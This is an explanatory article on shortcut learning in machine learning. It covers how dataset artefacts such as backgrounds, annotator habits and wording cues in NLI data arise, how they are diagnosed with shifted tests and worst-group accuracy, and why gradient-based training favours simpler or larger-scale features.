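# Shortcut learning: why models imitate dataset artefacts, and how the failure is diagnosed

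## What is a shortcut, and how does it differ from the intended task?

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine learning in which a model learns a pattern that predicts the right answers in its training data, without doing the task its designers intended. The model does well on ordinary tests, because they contain the same pattern, but badly when the pattern changes. The usual example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. Researchers have studied the problem under several names, including spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) argue that these all describe one fundamental issue.

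### Learning from labelled examples

The problem is easiest to see in supervised learning. People collect inputs, say photographs, and attach to each one the answer they want, called its label. The model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it (its parameters) that takes an input and returns a guess at the label. A loss function turns each guess into a penalty, small for a good guess and large for a bad one, and training adjusts the parameters so as to make the average penalty small. For a model $f$ and $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the average is

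$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

A model could reach a low loss by memorising its examples, so developers split the data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. The random split makes the two parts closely resemble each other, so this is called an in-distribution test. A shifted test uses examples that were deliberately drawn differently.

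The loss $L$ depends on a rule only through its outputs $f(x_i)$. If two rules, $f$ and $g$, give the same output on every example in the collection, then $L(f) = L(g)$ and their test scores also match. The rules may still disagree completely about a photograph outside the collection, so neither the loss nor the test score can be used to tell which rule the designers wanted. More data of the same sort won't help if the rules agree on that data too.

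D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. They found that training runs that differ only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that determines the random choices in training, can produce models that rely on different shortcuts.

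The random split hides some of the evidence that might help distinguish a shortcut from the intended task. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test fairer in one sense, but it removes the record of which patterns hold from writer to writer. That record matters to Arjovsky and colleagues because they count a correlation as spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it did in the past.

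### Four levels of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Most possible rules are useless, but some fit the training data. Some of those also pass an in-distribution test, including the intended rule, which keeps working when the data shift. The paper illustrates these levels with the toy problem of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The table shows which rules are eliminated at each level.

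| Kind of rule | Fits training data | Passes in-distribution test | Passes shifted test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | no | no | no | Answer "star" whenever any pixel is white |
| Overfitting | yes | no | no | Memorise the training pictures |
| Shortcut | yes | yes | no | Go by where the object is |
| Intended rule | yes | yes | yes | Go by the object's shape |

Geirhos and colleagues trained neural networks to tell stars from moons, using 4,000 pictures, half with a star and half with a moon. Stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. A three-layer network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, reached 100% accuracy on these pictures. On 2,000 test pictures in which either shape could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because it had learned the shapes' locations.

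Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole picture and averages the results across positions. It scored 100% on both sets, and they note that its design prevents it from using location as a shortcut. The network may still not have learned shape. Moons are smaller than stars in these pictures, so a rule that counts white pixels would also work when the location changes. A shifted test can catch a shortcut only if the shift disturbs the feature the shortcut uses, so exposing this rule would require a test with randomised sizes.

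Overfitting and shortcut learning both lead to failure on new data, but the standard test on held-out data detects only overfitting. An overfitted model relies on peculiarities of its training examples, so it does worse on the held-out part of the dataset, which lacks them. A shortcut feature is present in the held-out part too, so a model that relies on it can still do well there. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a much bigger dataset doesn't eliminate shortcuts, since systematic biases persist even in very large collections.

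### Cows, camels and the worst group

The best-known version of the cow-on-grass example is a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network trained to tell the animals apart can keep its training error low by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach.

There is some evidence for the story. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran only a handful of cow photographs through a commercial image-labelling service, which labelled a cow in a pasture correctly but missed or poorly classified cows at the seaside. Their main experiment used wildlife cameras fixed at 20 places in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on pictures from ten of the cameras got 19.06% of new pictures from those cameras wrong, and 41.04% of pictures from cameras it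 had not seen, although the overall mix of species was similar. The background cannot be the whole explanation, because cropping the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, reduced errors but still left more than twice as many at the new places (19.56%, against 8.14%). Lighting and camera type also vary between sites.

Suppose a test set contains 500 cows and 500 camels, and 95% of each stand on their usual ground, which is grass for cows and sand for camels. One rule classifies the animals using only the background. Another uses only the animal's shape and gets 7% wrong on either background, because some animals are blurred or half hidden.

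| Group | Number in in-distribution test | Number in shifted test | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 25 | 100% | 93% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 475 | 0% | 93% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 25 | 100% | 93% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 475 | 0% | 93% |
| **All animals, in-distribution test** | 1,000 | – | **95%** | **93%** |
| **All animals, shifted test** | – | 1,000 | **5%** | **93%** |

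Developers usually choose between candidate models by their accuracy on held-out data, so on the in-distribution test they would pick the background rule. If $p$ is the share of animals on their usual ground, the background rule scores $p$ and the shape rule scores 0.93 whatever $p$ is. The background rule scores higher whenever $p$ is above 0.93, so its two-point lead depends on where people photograph animals.

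This situation is worse than the one with the stars and moons. There, location and shape both fitted the training data perfectly, so a training method could have settled on shape without losing accuracy. Here, the intended rule lowers accuracy on the test that developers use to choose a model. D'Amour and colleagues call it a structural failure when the shortcut scores higher, and underspecification when the scores tie. Better training practices might be enough to break a tie, but resolving a structural conflict requires changing the data or the measure of success.

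One such measure is worst-group accuracy. A group is a combination of a label and a value of the suspected shortcut feature, such as "cow on sand". One computes accuracy separately in each group and reports the lowest:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f) = \min_{g}\ \Pr\big[f(x) = y \;\big|\; (x,y) \text{ in group } g\big].$$

This is 0% for the background rule and 93% for the shape rule. Both figures are the same in the two tests, because changing the number of animals in a group does not change how well a rule works within that group.

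Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it on a dataset with the same 95-to-5 proportions. They pasted birds cut from photographs on to new scenes, so that 95% of waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of landbirds had land. A standard image network trained on these pictures had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, with each combination of bird and background weighted as in training, but only 60.0% in the worst of these groups. A rule that used only the background would have scored zero in that group, and a rule that used only the bird should have done about as well on either background, so the network was probably using both. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because the network classified every training picture correctly. The smallest group had only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, few enough that the network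 could have memorised them.

Worst-group accuracy can detect only shortcuts that researchers already suspect, because they must think of a feature, such as the background, before they can group the pictures by it.

### The same problem in language

Much of the research on shortcuts in text uses a task called natural language inference, or NLI. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (the label for this is "neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their crowd workers this example, with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

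- "There are animals outdoors" follows from the premise: entailment.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true: neutral.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene: contradiction.

The intended rule has to compare the two sentences. But the way people wrote the hypotheses in such datasets made words like "never" and "nobody" disproportionately common in contradictions. A model can gain accuracy by answering "contradiction" when one of these words appears, much as the cow classifier does by detecting grass. Sagawa and colleagues divided another NLI dataset, MultiNLI, into six groups by label and by the presence of a negation word. BERT, a standard language model at the time, had an accuracy of 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

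### Who decides what is intended

NLI also shows how much an "intended task" depends on convention. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the right label is neutral if they may describe different events. Logic alone doesn't determine which reading to use, so Bowman and colleagues told their workers to treat both sentences as captions for one photograph. Even so, when they collected five judgements each for about a tenth of their pairs, all five agreed in only 58% of cases, though at least three agreed in 98%.

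Steinmann and colleagues make the same point with birds. The water behind a bird is spurious when the task is to identify the kind of bird, but it is the relevant feature when the task is to sort pictures by habitat, and the plumage is then spurious. Both tasks could use the same pictures and even the same labels. Their definition therefore starts from a task and the features people regard as relevant to it. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a shortcut arises when a model relies on such a correlation.

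Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use a narrower definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, requiring a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that the strength of a correlation should have no bearing on whether it is spurious. The stars and moons example supports their objection, because location predicted the label perfectly in training but was still the wrong thing to learn. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have clear expectations about it, as they do for cows.

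### Clever Hans

The problem is older than computers. In the early 1900s a horse named Hans toured Germany answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and in 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, traced the answers to the questioners, who grew tense as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, without noticing. Hans then stopped tapping. He got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also needed a questioner who knew the answer. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, treats this condition as the central lesson for anyone designing experiments.

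For the horse Clever Hans, the intended task was arithmetic and the shortcut feature was the questioner's posture. Every public performance was an in-distribution test because Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer, so more performances would not have revealed the shortcut. Pfungst's trials were shifted tests because they removed the cue. Some critics still find a gap in them because Pfungst never managed to draw wrong answers from Hans by giving him false cues.

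Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule of caution from the same field to machine learning. In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process where a lower one would do. In their version, nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability, such as understanding language, if shortcut learning adequately explains its score. The rule concerns the burden of proof, and they do not deny that networks can acquire such abilities. It applies to successes as much as to failures. For example, counting white pixels remains an adequate explanation of the convolutional network's perfect score until someone varies the size of the stars and moons.

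## Where do misleading patterns in datasets come from?

Many language datasets consist of sentences that paid workers wrote for the purpose, sometimes thousands per person. The workers' habits unintentionally leave patterns in the text, called annotation artefacts, and some of these predict the labels. Other misleading patterns come from the instructions the workers received, from how developers selected their material, or from regularities in the world, such as cows standing on grass more often than on sand.

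### How workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses

The best-known case is SNLI, the inference dataset that Bowman and colleagues built at Stanford. Each worker saw a premise, taken from a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label (entailment, neutral and contradiction), so they knew the label before they chose the words.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested whether the label could be predicted from the words of the hypothesis. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which has more varied premises, it scored 53.9% on the genres it had trained on and 52.3% on new ones, against a baseline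 of about 35%.

To find the telltale words, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\; p(\text{label})}.$$

This measure is positive when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. Gururangan and colleagues also added 100 to every count so that rare words would not top the list. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports how often a hypothesis containing the word has a particular label, which is easier to read. The table combines some of these percentages for SNLI with the explanations Gururangan and colleagues suggest.

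| Word in hypothesis | Label it points to | Share with that label | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| outdoors | entailment | 78.8% | A safe generalisation from "beach" or another particular scene |
| instrument | entailment | 74.4% | A safe generalisation from "guitar" |
| favorite | neutral | 88.7% | Adds a plausible detail that the caption doesn't settle |
| Nobody | contradiction | 99.7% | Denies that anyone is in the scene |
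| cats | contradiction | 93.4% | Many of the photographs showed dogs |
| naked | contradiction | 88.7% | Contradicts any mention of clothes |

Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifier's score must come from many small cues, including length. Half of the neutral hypotheses had nine or more words, since workers tended to add something, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have made entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

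These patterns don't make any single example wrong. "Nobody is outside" does contradict a caption about people in a park. The problem is how often such wording appears with each label, and it also affects models that see both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone and examples that it had not. The best of three full NLI models got 93.4% of the first group right and 72.7% of the second. Some of that gap might reflect examples that are harder for other reasons, but the cues clearly don't explain all of the model's success, since 72.7% is well above chance.

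Results across datasets also suggest that the cues come from how people wrote the sentences. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and tested it on other datasets. They scored it by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The model scored 0.85 on SNLI and about 0.64 on MultiNLI, where workers also wrote hypotheses on request. It scored only 0.51 on the part of the JOCI dataset that pairs SNLI premises with automatically generated hypotheses. A model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46 there, slightly worse than guessing. However, the SNLI model still scored 0.63 on SICK, another dataset with automatically paired sentences, which somewhat weakens the contrast.

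### What the instructions contribute

SNLI's instructions to workers included an example about two dogs running through a field. Its sample answers mentioned "animals outdoors", a purpose ("to catch a stick") and a couch, and each of these resembles an artefact found in the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the example had primed the workers, but they had no comparison group of workers who hadn't seen it.

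Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this effect in 14 later datasets, most of them for question answering. They identified the most common phrase pattern among the sample questions in each set of instructions, then counted it in the questions that workers wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the samples and about 60% of the collected data. For a dataset about the duration of events, all three sample questions began with "how long", as did 87.6% of the questions in its test set.

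People might ask "how long" about durations even without sample questions in the instructions, so Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples. The dominant pattern made up 68% of the duration questions with samples and 38% without. For the other task, which involves working out whom a text refers to, the shares were 32% and 8%. Ten students are a small group, but the difference is large and suggests that the samples roughly doubled an existing tendency in the first task and quadrupled it in the second.

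These patterns make the dataset less varied, but they are less direct than the SNLI cues, since a question that begins with "how long" doesn't reveal its own answer. On DROP, a dataset of arithmetic questions about short texts, a model trained only on questions with the dominant pattern scored 75.7 out of 100 on such questions and 31.8 on the rest. Training on all the questions raised the second score to 78.9 and closed the gap. The test set also over-represents the dominant pattern, so an ordinary test would have hidden most of the first model's weakness.

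### Models that learn the annotator

In many datasets, a few workers write much of the text, and their personal habits can become cues. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied this in MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One worker had written 24% of OpenBookQA. Giving BERT each writer's identifier as an extra input raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance.

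A model doesn't normally receive such identifiers, but it may be able to infer them. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify a question's author from its text. They measured its performance with F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the leading MultiNLI writers.

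Geva and colleagues then held out all the examples by some writers and tested on those. With groups of five minor contributors to OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. A drop could also mean that a particular writer's questions were hard, so they took each of the most productive writers in turn and moved up to 30% of that person's examples into the training set. If the questions were simply hard, training on a few more of them should have made little difference. Accuracy on the remainder rose by 10 to 20 points in the two question-answering datasets, and hardly at all in MultiNLI, which is far larger and less dependent on a few people. They recommend that different people write the training and test sets.

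### Data written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to write dataset examples, which in a sense gives a dataset a single prolific author. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b SNLI's original instructions and a third of its training premises. Each model wrote about 134,000 training hypotheses. They checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone.

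| Who wrote the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with | Accuracy of BERT from the hypothesis alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers (SNLI) | 92.7% | 72% |
| Mistral 7b | 83.7% | 86% |
| Llama-2 70b | 89.7% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% |

GPT-4 produced the most accurate labels but also the strongest artefacts, so checking that labels are correct does not prevent artefacts. It most often contradicted a caption by placing people in water, and "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Mistral most often used "sitting on a bench". Some of the words that predict the label, including "couch" for Mistral, came from the sample answers in the prompt. Sample answers may have primed the human workers in a similar way.

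The patterns in the generated hypotheses resemble those in human-written ones. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on the human data scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than its score on human hypotheses. All three models that generated hypotheses date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the output or ask for variety, so newer models with more careful prompts may produce fewer of these patterns.

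### Selection and the real world

Artefacts can arise even when nobody writes the examples. Photographers prefer good light and a subject in the middle of the frame, as Beery and colleagues point out, and people who assemble a collection then select from those photographs. These choices leave patterns that a neural network can detect. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a network learned to tell which of three large image collections a picture came from. It was right for 84.7% of new pictures, while guessing would be right for about a third. Researchers have since run the same kind of test on other material, including 15 public collections of brain scans, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026).

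A recognisable source is harmless if each label makes up the same share of every source, but it becomes a shortcut feature when, for example, most pictures of one class come from one collection. Hospital-specific marks on medical scans can create the same kind of shortcut.

Some misleading patterns reflect real regularities in the world. The wildlife cameras that Beery and colleagues used fire automatically, so no photographer chose the shots. But each site had its own mix of species, so recognising the site would help a classifier guess the animal. Similarly, cows often stand on grass, and film reviews that use the word "amazing" are mostly favourable. Nobody made a mistake in collecting such data, which makes it harder to decide whether the correlation is spurious.

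### Should a single word ever predict the label?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position, that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language-understanding task. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and so reads the rest of the sentence before judging the review. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful for simply sorting reviews, but they are concerned with data meant to test or teach understanding, where a model should have to combine words.

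They model biased data collection as a process of rejection. Suppose that half of all possible examples containing "amazing" are positive. A writer who thinks of a negative one discards it with probability $r$ and thinks again, but keeps all the positive ones. The share of positive examples among those kept is then

$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ this is two thirds, however many examples the writer produces. Hiring more writers helps if their biases cancel out, but not if they all share a bias from reading the same instructions.

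The statistical test asks whether a word's label shares are further from equal than chance would explain. If a word occurs $n$ times and a fraction $\hat p$ of those examples have a given label, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $p_0$ is the fraction expected with no bias, one third for SNLI's three labels. Gardner and colleagues used a 1% significance level. Testing 28,000 words at that level would flag about 280 innocent ones, so they divided the 1% by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction), which means that $z$ has to exceed about 4.96.

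In an invented example, the word "kitchen" occurs in 900 hypotheses, of which 390 are contradictions, so $\hat p = 0.433$. The denominator of $z$ is $\sqrt{0.222/900} = 0.0157$, so $z = 0.100/0.0157 \approx 6.4$, and the word counts as an artefact. If it occurred only 90 times, with 39 contradictions, the proportion would be the same, but $z$ would be about 2.0 and the word would not count as an artefact. At 90,000 occurrences, a contradiction share of 34.2% would be enough for it to count. The test therefore measures how sure one can be that a bias exists, not how much the bias would help a model.

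The test flagged many words in SNLI, including "to" and "for" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment). To see whether such mild cues affect a model, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an SNLI-trained ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The model gave each label a higher probability for the 50 words with the highest $z$ for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats those words in a sentence.

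Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the rule treats very different correlations alike. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label, so both violate the rule. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is also the one likely to fail on new data, because other reviewers could easily dislike pizza but are much less likely to use "amazing" as a complaint.

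A word can also pass Gardner and colleagues' test even when it matters a great deal. Suppose reviewers write "was great", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't great" equally often. The first two are positive and the last two negative, so neither "great" nor "wasn't" predicts the label alone, although changing either one flips it. Real people don't negate half of what they write, so in ordinary text almost every word will be correlated with some label even if nobody was biased. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can identify the harmful correlations. This seems right, but the test is still useful for listing correlations to check.

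*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes the distinction more exact with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label changes that label to the one the feature is associated with. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" in an NLI hypothesis is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it along with its context. Negation in SNLI is a difficult case because its correlation with contradiction comes both from the word's meaning and from the workers' habit of using it to write contradictions.

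### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that adding or removing examples to even out skewed proportions can't completely solve the problem. Their toy training set has four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, as the single-word rule requires. A model can still memorise the pairs, and one that has learned "very good" as a positive sign will misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would require "very good" to be negative as often as positive, and a model could then no longer learn from the data what the words mean.

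They also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, for example, and a reader who knows this can make a sensible guess when a text doesn't say how the recipient feels. A model trained on fully balanced data would not learn that default assumption. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they do not want a model to have a default, and they agree that partial balancing can help.

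Removing misleading patterns from a dataset involves a trade-off. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting every contradiction example with the word "no" would create a new artefact, because the word would then appear mostly in the other two classes. Liu and colleagues removed all SNLI training examples containing a phrase pattern that pointed to one label more than 70% of the time, which left 43.8% of the data. InferSent, an older natural language inference (NLI) model, then scored 61.5% on test examples whose patterns pointed to the wrong label, up from 58.9% with the full training set. Its accuracy on the whole test set fell from 84.5% to 80.9%. Part of that fall came from having less data, since training on a random sample of the same size gave 82.8%.

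Schwartz and Stanovsky favour adding examples of negation, sarcasm and other contexts that change a word's effect, and letting models abstain when a text is ambiguous. They gave a sentence beginning "To my great surprise" to a sentiment classifier that had no option to abstain. The sentence said only that a film was different from what the writer had expected, but the classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence.

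## Why does training favour the shortcut over the intended feature?

Dataset artefacts explain why a shortcut is available, but not why a model would use it when the intended feature predicts the labels just as well. Part of the reason is the arithmetic of training, which a model with only two features can illustrate.

### A model with two features

Suppose each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each example consists of two numbers, a shortcut feature $s = 5y$ and an intended feature $c = y$. The sign of either number gives the label every time, so the two features are equally predictive, but the shortcut feature has five times the scale. The model computes a score, $f = w_s s + w_c c$, and answers $+1$ if the score is positive. Training minimises the logistic loss,

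$$\ell = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = yf = 5w_s + w_c.$$

The quantity $m$ is the margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows as the model becomes more confident.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train such a model, changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss (the gradient). With both weights starting at zero and a step size of $\eta$, each step adds

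$$\Delta w_s = \frac{5\eta}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \Delta w_c = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At the first step, $m = 0$, so the weights become $2.5\eta$ and $0.5\eta$, a ratio of 5 to 1. The score multiplies each weight by its feature, so the shortcut's larger scale counts a second time. The shortcut contributes $12.5\eta$ to the score and the intended feature $0.5\eta$, a ratio of 25 to 1.

Later steps keep these ratios but become much smaller, because the factor $1/(1+e^m)$ shrinks as the model grows confident. With $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.5 at the first step, 0.21 at the second and less than 0.0004 after 1,000 steps. By then the shortcut lets the model predict every training label with near certainty, so hardly any gradient is left for learning the intended feature. The table gives the results after 1,000 steps for shortcuts of different scales.

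| Scale of the shortcut feature | Final weight of the intended feature | Its share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 4.57 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.64 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 4% |

All three models classify every training example correctly. But if the shortcut feature changes sign at test time, the last model gets every example wrong, because the intended feature adds 0.30 to the margin and the shortcut subtracts about 7.6.

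A developer could fix this model by rescaling its inputs. That isn't possible with a photograph, because the network has to compute "bird" and "background" from pixels instead of receiving them as separate inputs. Scale in the two-feature model stands for whatever makes one feature easier to learn than another.

### Gradient starvation

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect, in a setting where the dominant feature was the more frequent one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, later gave it an exact definition. If $z_c^*$ is the trained network's response to the intended feature, and $\sigma_s$ is the strength of the shortcut feature, then the shortcut starves the intended feature when

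$$\frac{d z_c^*}{d(\sigma_s^2)} < 0.$$

Strengthening the shortcut weakens the response to the intended feature, as it does down the rows of the table. They proved this for a simplified model of a very wide network, with two features that differ in strength and occur together in some examples.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}f^2$ to the loss. The penalty grows with the size of the score $f$, so the model can't reach the lowest loss by becoming ever more confident in the shortcut. This can only help if the features disagree in some examples. It would not help the two-feature model, where every example pushes the weights in the same 5-to-1 direction whatever the loss function.

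Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by training a model to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the shortcut, because only 0.85% of the training photographs show blond men. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the penalty on coloured MNIST digits, where it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% after the link between colour and label reversed. This is weaker evidence for starvation, because a model that minimised its training loss would have used colour even without starvation. A quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted about 85% in training. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty using the test data.

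The experiment shows how the penalty works. When shown colour without a digit, the ordinary and penalised networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the shortcut. When shown both features, the ordinary network scored 23.9% and the penalised network scored 67.2%. The penalised network had also learned shape and was less confident about colour, so shape could outweigh colour.

### What makes a feature easy to learn

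One explanation is that training favours the simpler feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. They stacked small pictures in pairs, with a handwritten 0 above a car in one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck in the other. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the vehicle with a random one made essentially no difference to their outputs, although one of the networks scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

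Another of their experiments made the simple feature less accurate than the alternatives. Each example had 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number predicted the label 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers predicted the label perfectly, but its range was divided into seven bands that alternated between the two labels, so a model needed six thresholds to use it. Small networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the first number across examples, so they were using nothing else. Without the first number in the data, the same networks learned the banded features and scored 100%. Relying on the simple feature therefore lowered their accuracy by about five points even on an in-distribution test, and a search over training settings did not recover those points.

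These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers build data in which the features are obvious. With photographs, it is harder to say how many straight pieces are needed to recognise a feature such as a waterbird.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use the broader notion of availability, meaning anything that makes a feature easier for a model to extract than its accuracy would suggest. They varied availability and accuracy separately. In one set of experiments, the intended feature predicted 90% of labels and the shortcut feature 85%, but the shortcut's scale was 64 times as large. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks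 did so more. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, a standard image network also favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was less accurate. This may be why models so often rely on backgrounds rather than the objects in front of them.

Under an approximate rule derived for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's scale and $\mu$ rises with its accuracy. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$ and 85% to $\mu = 1.04$, so a feature with 85% accuracy would dominate one with 90% accuracy once its scale was about 1.24 times as large. The derivation assumes a very wide network and tightly clustered data, so the exact threshold may not carry over to real networks.

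Hermann and colleagues found little such bias in linear models, unlike in the two-feature example, because their data differ. The two features in the example predict the label equally well, so scale can determine which one the model uses. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature is sometimes wrong, and one particular combination of the two gives the lowest loss. A linear model can reach that combination at any scale by adjusting its weights.

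The same preference appears in language models, which developers train first on a large body of text (pre-training) and then on examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a fine-tuned model would rely on superficial cues when pre-training had already given it information about grammar. They measured how easily a classifier could extract each feature from a pre-trained model by counting the bits needed to transmit the feature's values with the classifier's help. A feature that a classifier learns quickly needs few bits.

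Researchers built 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Each paired an intended feature, such as a verb agreeing with its subject, with a shortcut feature, such as the sentence's length or an opening word like "often". At first the two features always occurred together. The researchers then added counterexamples that had only the shortcut feature, as 0.1% to 50% of the data, and recorded the smallest share at which the model performed almost perfectly. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pre-trained language model. When the intended feature was the easier one, models used it without any counterexamples.

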